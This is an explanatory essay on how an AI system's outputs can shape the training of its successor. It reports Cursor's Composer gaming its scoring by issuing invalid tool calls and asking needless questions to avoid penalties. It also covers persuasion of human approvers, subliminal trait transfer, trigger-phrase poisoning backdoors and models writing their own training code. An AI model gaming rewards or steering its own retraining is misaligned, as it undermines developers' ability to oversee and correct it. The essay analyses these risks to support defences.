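An update decision differs from this quiz in most important ways. The participants were members of the public answering general questions within a few minutes, with nobody to consult and no procedure to follow. An approver has test results, a colleague who must also agree, and usually enough time to check. The higher stakes should also make approvers more careful. The researchers had told the model to persuade participants, so the experiment did not test whether a model would try to do so unasked.

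Other differences make the approver's position worse. The quiz lasted minutes, while a technician may work with the same system for months and find its advice correct hundreds of times. Following that advice without checking is then a reasonable habit for most purposes, but a single bad recommendation at the update station can do harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now.

The experiment therefore gives no usable estimate of how often an approver would go along with a bad update. It does make it hard to argue that people will resist a system's advice simply because they have something to lose. A second approver who reads the same persuasive text adds little protection, because the text could persuade both. It would help more to show one of them only the test results, without the system's recommendation.

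## Whether a system's outputs can change its weights through later training

Suppose the operator of the isolated Llama server has closed every chain to the update station and keeps the approvers away from the model. The operator also stores customers' conversations, and twice a year the developer trains a new version on them, which a technician installs using the ten-step procedure. This breaks no rules, but the old model wrote about half of the text used to train the new version, so its outputs still affect the new weights.

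This is training feedback, the influence of a system's outputs on the data, code or scores that go into training its next version. It can happen in three ways:

- the developer trains on text that the system wrote;
- the system changes its users, and the developer trains on what those users then do;
- the system writes code for the training program or grades the answers that training rewards.

### Influence and control

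The new weights can be written as

W′ = T(o, r)

where o is everything the running system has put out, r is everything else that enters training, and T is the developer's whole process, including the tests and the decision to install. The system influences its successor if some change in o would change W′. It controls its successor if it could choose o so as to get the behaviour it selects, for most values of r that it is likely to meet.

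A system's outputs almost unavoidably influence its later weights, as the doorbell example showed. The fourth premise of the isolation guarantee, that the system does not select its own new weights, fails only if the system controls what those weights become. Control requires much more than influence, because the system's outputs would have to depend on their effect on later training, and that effect would have to survive the developer's filters and tests.

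### Retraining every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Daily Dose of Data Science dates that account to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into scores. The training program uses the scores to adjust all the weights, and automatic tests check the new version for serious regressions. If it passes, Cursor puts it into service. The cycle takes about five hours.

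The method seems to improve the product. In comparisons with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

The training also produced two habits that Cursor did not want. The first involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid call, and Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training can produce this habit without any planning by the model. Suppose a real attempt at some task succeeds one time in five, and training adds a point for success and subtracts one for failure. The average score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training makes real attempts less likely. Discarded examples carry no penalty, so invalid calls can become more likely as real attempts become less likely.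 Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of attempting difficult edits. Part of its score came from the edits it made, so asking a question carried no risk of a lower score. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the scoring.

In both cases, the model's outputs shaped later weights in a direction that nobody at the company had chosen. The model influenced its training but did not control it, since the direction came from a gap in the scoring and Cursor reversed it. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in front of real users than in simulations, because people with work to finish notice when the model stops helping. Their argument is convincing for faults that annoy users, but much less so for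 a habit that users enjoy, such as flattery, which could raise the score while making the advice worse.

Cursor is unlikely to remain the only example. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar design, in which a training component receives users' decisions to accept or reject code and sends new weights back to the running agent.

An isolated system couldn't keep to this schedule of almost five updates a day, one every five hours, because turning the keys on 1,000 servers once takes about 167 hours of work. Isolation therefore greatly slows training feedback, but each update can still include that feedback.

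### When repeated retraining settles

If a system changes its users, the next version learns from the changed users and changes them again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows under what conditions this process stabilizes. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

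Let θ stand for the model's weights, and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that people produce while that model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on one piece of data z. Each retraining picks the weights with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous version brought about:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Three numbers determine whether this is certain to settle.

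- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the weights move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by how much probability one would have to shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
- The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the weights change.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when either the weights or the data change.

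If two versions start a certain distance apart, one retraining leaves them at most εβ/γ times that distance apart. The process therefore converges on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

At a stable point, retraining on the latest data returns the same weights.

Take a model with one weight θ, the number of worked examples it puts in each answer. People who have never used it want 1. Using it accustoms them to more, so that they want 1 + θ/2. With the loss (z − θ)², both γ and β are 2, so γ/β is 1. The sensitivity ε is 1/2, and the condition holds. The best fit to the data is simply what users now want:

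θₜ₊₁ = 1 + θₜ/2

The versions run 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approach 2, with the remaining gap halving each time. Users now want twice as many examples as they did before they used the system, but a developer who compared the last two versions would see hardly any change and might conclude that the system had stopped affecting them.

A stronger reaction can prevent the process from settling. If users wanted 1 + θ, the versions would increase without limit: 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If they reacted against the system and wanted 1 − θ, the versions would alternate between 0 and 1. In both cases ε is 1, which does not satisfy the condition.

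This mathematics does not guarantee convergence for language models. The loss of a deep network generally does not curve upwards everywhere, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not assured if any one of the conditions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of directly on its weights. The original theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, but real users remember earlier versions. It does not cover deliberate influence either, because the system it describes never picks an output for its effect on the next training run.

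### When training rewards changing the data

Ordinary retraining takes the data as given. A procedure that also accounted for its own effect on the data could reduce its error by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their constants (μ = ε = 0.2), the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time if the forecast is 50 per cent. Repeated retraining settles on a forecast of 75 per cent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The forecast with the lowest average error is 83 per cent, even though the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time, because the coin has become predictable enough to make up for the mismatch.

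In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated which training methods exploit changes in the data caused by a model's own outputs. They call an incentive hidden if changing the data would improve the model's score but training does not lead the model to change it.

In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each if the program ignores its effect on later numbers. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes the randomness from the first one at the next step. If each number has a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives a total squared error of 2 per step on average, while predicting just over 0.5 for the second number lowers it to about 1.25. Learners given ordinary training still predicted zero. Krueger and colleagues then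 added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, this often produced learners that reduced their error by influencing the first number. This selection step isn't always necessary, since an ordinary method called Q-learning failed a related test in three of five runs.

They also simulated a news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them and leave if they dislike what they see. With population-based training, its predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weak learners could not learn to cause it.

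A developer that tries several versions on live users for a month and keeps the one with the best metrics applies a similar kind of selection. A version that made its users easier to please would do well, even if no one intended it. But Krueger and colleagues used very small models and built the changes in users' interests into the simulation. They did not test a language model or any system that could consider its own future retraining when choosing what to write.

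### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

It might seem safe to train on a system's text once someone has checked that the text is harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found an exception that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it on open models:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
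2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. The researchers train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it may now name cats far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues saw this only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. That condition is easy to meet when a system's outputs are used to train its next version, because developers often build both versions from the same base.

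Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Before training, one student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training through an adapter of width 32, the share was 50.4 per cent if the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but 12.9 per cent if it used none. With an adapter of width 2, the share fell to 1 per cent. The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained instead of an adapter, and it did not appear in Llama 3.1, the family in the running example.

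These results should reassure a developer who retrains the whole network more than one who updates a product through adapters and uses the same system prompt in training and deployment. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models they trained through the company's training service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so the finding about full training may not extend to it.

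Researchers chose the trait in these experiments and put it in the teacher's instructions. They did not test whether a deployed system could choose a trait itself, get the right outputs into its successor's training data, and have the trait survive everything else the developer does to the model.

### How little text is enough

A small share of the training data can be enough to change what a model learns, so a system's own outputs may matter even if they make up very little of that data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger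 and otherwise wrote normally. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The same pattern held when finished models were given further training. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

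The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which a chatbot writing 100 tokens per second could produce in 70 minutes, so the amount of text is no obstacle. However, Souly and colleagues assume an outside attacker who can write the documents exactly as needed, whereas a chatbot would have to use the same trigger in hundreds of separate conversations, and the developer would have to select those conversations for training. Copies of one model have identical weights, so they might arrive at the same trigger without exchanging messages, but the experiments don't test this.

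They also don't establish how well a backdoor survives the safety training that normally follows. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German.

### Models that write their own lessons

Some research systems are built specifically to let a model influence its own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model a short passage and had it write a list of things that follow from it. They then trained the model on the passage and the list and asked it questions without showing it the passage. The model therefore wrote some of its own training data, whereas in test-time training it learns from the text as it stands. If the list improved the model's answers, further training made it more likely to write lists of that kind.

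| Training material | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before it learned to write good lessons | 39.7% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, afterwards | 47.0% |

In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, a smaller model also chose training settings, such as the size of each training step. After learning to choose them, it made choices that led to a correct answer 72.5 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent. The test used only eight puzzles, which were selected to be solvable.

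These models come closer to control than Composer does, because their output determines what they learn and, in the puzzles, also how they learn it. But Zweiger and colleagues defined success by supplying the questions and correct answers, and training reinforced only lessons that raised the score. For material without questions, they suggest having the model write those too. That would remove an important check on the model, because it would then supply both the lesson and the test of whether the lesson worked.

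The models also lost some of what they had learned earlier as updates accumulated, so they could not reliably preserve their own abilities, let alone a chosen trait. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but limits its experiments to training data and settings that a fixed procedure applies. Neither work tests whether a model would use self-edits for anything other than improving its score.

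On an isolated machine, such a lesson has no effect until somebody trains on it and installs the new weights. People can read the lesson first, which is far easier than inspecting 8 billion weights, but the number lists show that harmless-looking text can carry information a reader can't see.

### Code and scores from the system

A model can also affect its successor by helping to write the training program. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines itself and acknowledges gaps in how it attributes them. The figure covers the company's whole codebase, so Claude's share of the training code could be higher or lower.

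Claude works on training infrastructure. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix.

Cursor's rule for discarding invalid tool calls was a small part of its training system, but it changed how later versions of the model behaved. A model that wrote the code for such a rule would influence its successor's weights even if none of its text entered the training data.

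People can catch a bad rule when they review the code, but Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. According to the company's own analysis, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A model reviewing code written by a model from the same family may also miss the same mistakes.

Similarly, if a model's scores determine which answers training rewards, any bias in those scores becomes part of the next version.

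Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects each version of Claude could eventually be built by the one before it, without human involvement. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and that people still choose the goals. It also warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors. Anthropic's figures show how much opportunity Claude has to influence later versions, but not whether it has ever done so on purpose.

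### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Training on the system's text | Training on changed users | Code and scores from the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time to inspect the text | The same result, later | Time to review the code |
| Data provenance | Shows which text to remove | Shows who had used the system | Shows who wrote what, if the records cover code and grades |
| Excluding the system's outputs | Removes the labelled text | No help | Helps only if people or another model take over the work |
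| Independent testing before installation | Finds faults that testers look for | Misses most changes in users | Finds faults that testers look for |

Delay gives people time to notice a problem, but it does not change the end result of repeated retraining. In the worked example, ten retrainings bring the model within 0.002 of its final value of 2. That takes about two days at Cursor's pace and ten years at one update a year. Delay also means that the training data come from older versions of the model. Jackson and colleagues want data from the current version or one very close to it, because older data make training harder and more likely to push a habit too far.

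*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining settles in more cases if it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the earlier example, users wanted 1 − θ, which made the versions alternate between 0 and 1. If the developer instead averages the last two rounds of data, the versions go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and approach 0.5, although the system still influences its users.

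Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training material came from. The record prevents nothing by itself, but the developer needs it to exclude the system's outputs and to trace a fault to its source. Filtering has to use the source because a filter that checked only content would miss the number lists. The record fails when users publish the system's text elsewhere and the developer collects it from the web without a label.

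Excluding those outputs from training is the most direct remedy for subliminal learning and for poisoned text, but it removes data that developers may need. Cursor's method depends on such outputs, and Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that the largest models will have used all public human-written text by 2028. Exclusion also doesn't stop a system from affecting its weights by changing its users. In the worked example, the model would still end up at 2 even if all the training data were requests that people wrote themselves.

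Independent testing is the only one of the four that examines the finished weights, so it can catch a fault whatever its cause. The testers need their own questions and a grader unrelated to the running model. Even then, they will find only the faults they test for. Cursor tested every version before release, yet it discovered the habit of asking questions through monitoring rather than testing. A backdoor with a secret trigger is even harder to find.

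Testing the model alone also can't show how much it has changed its users. To measure that, the developer could withhold the system from a randomly chosen group and compare the group's requests with everyone else's. In the example, the group without access would still want 1 worked example per answer, while regular users would want 2.
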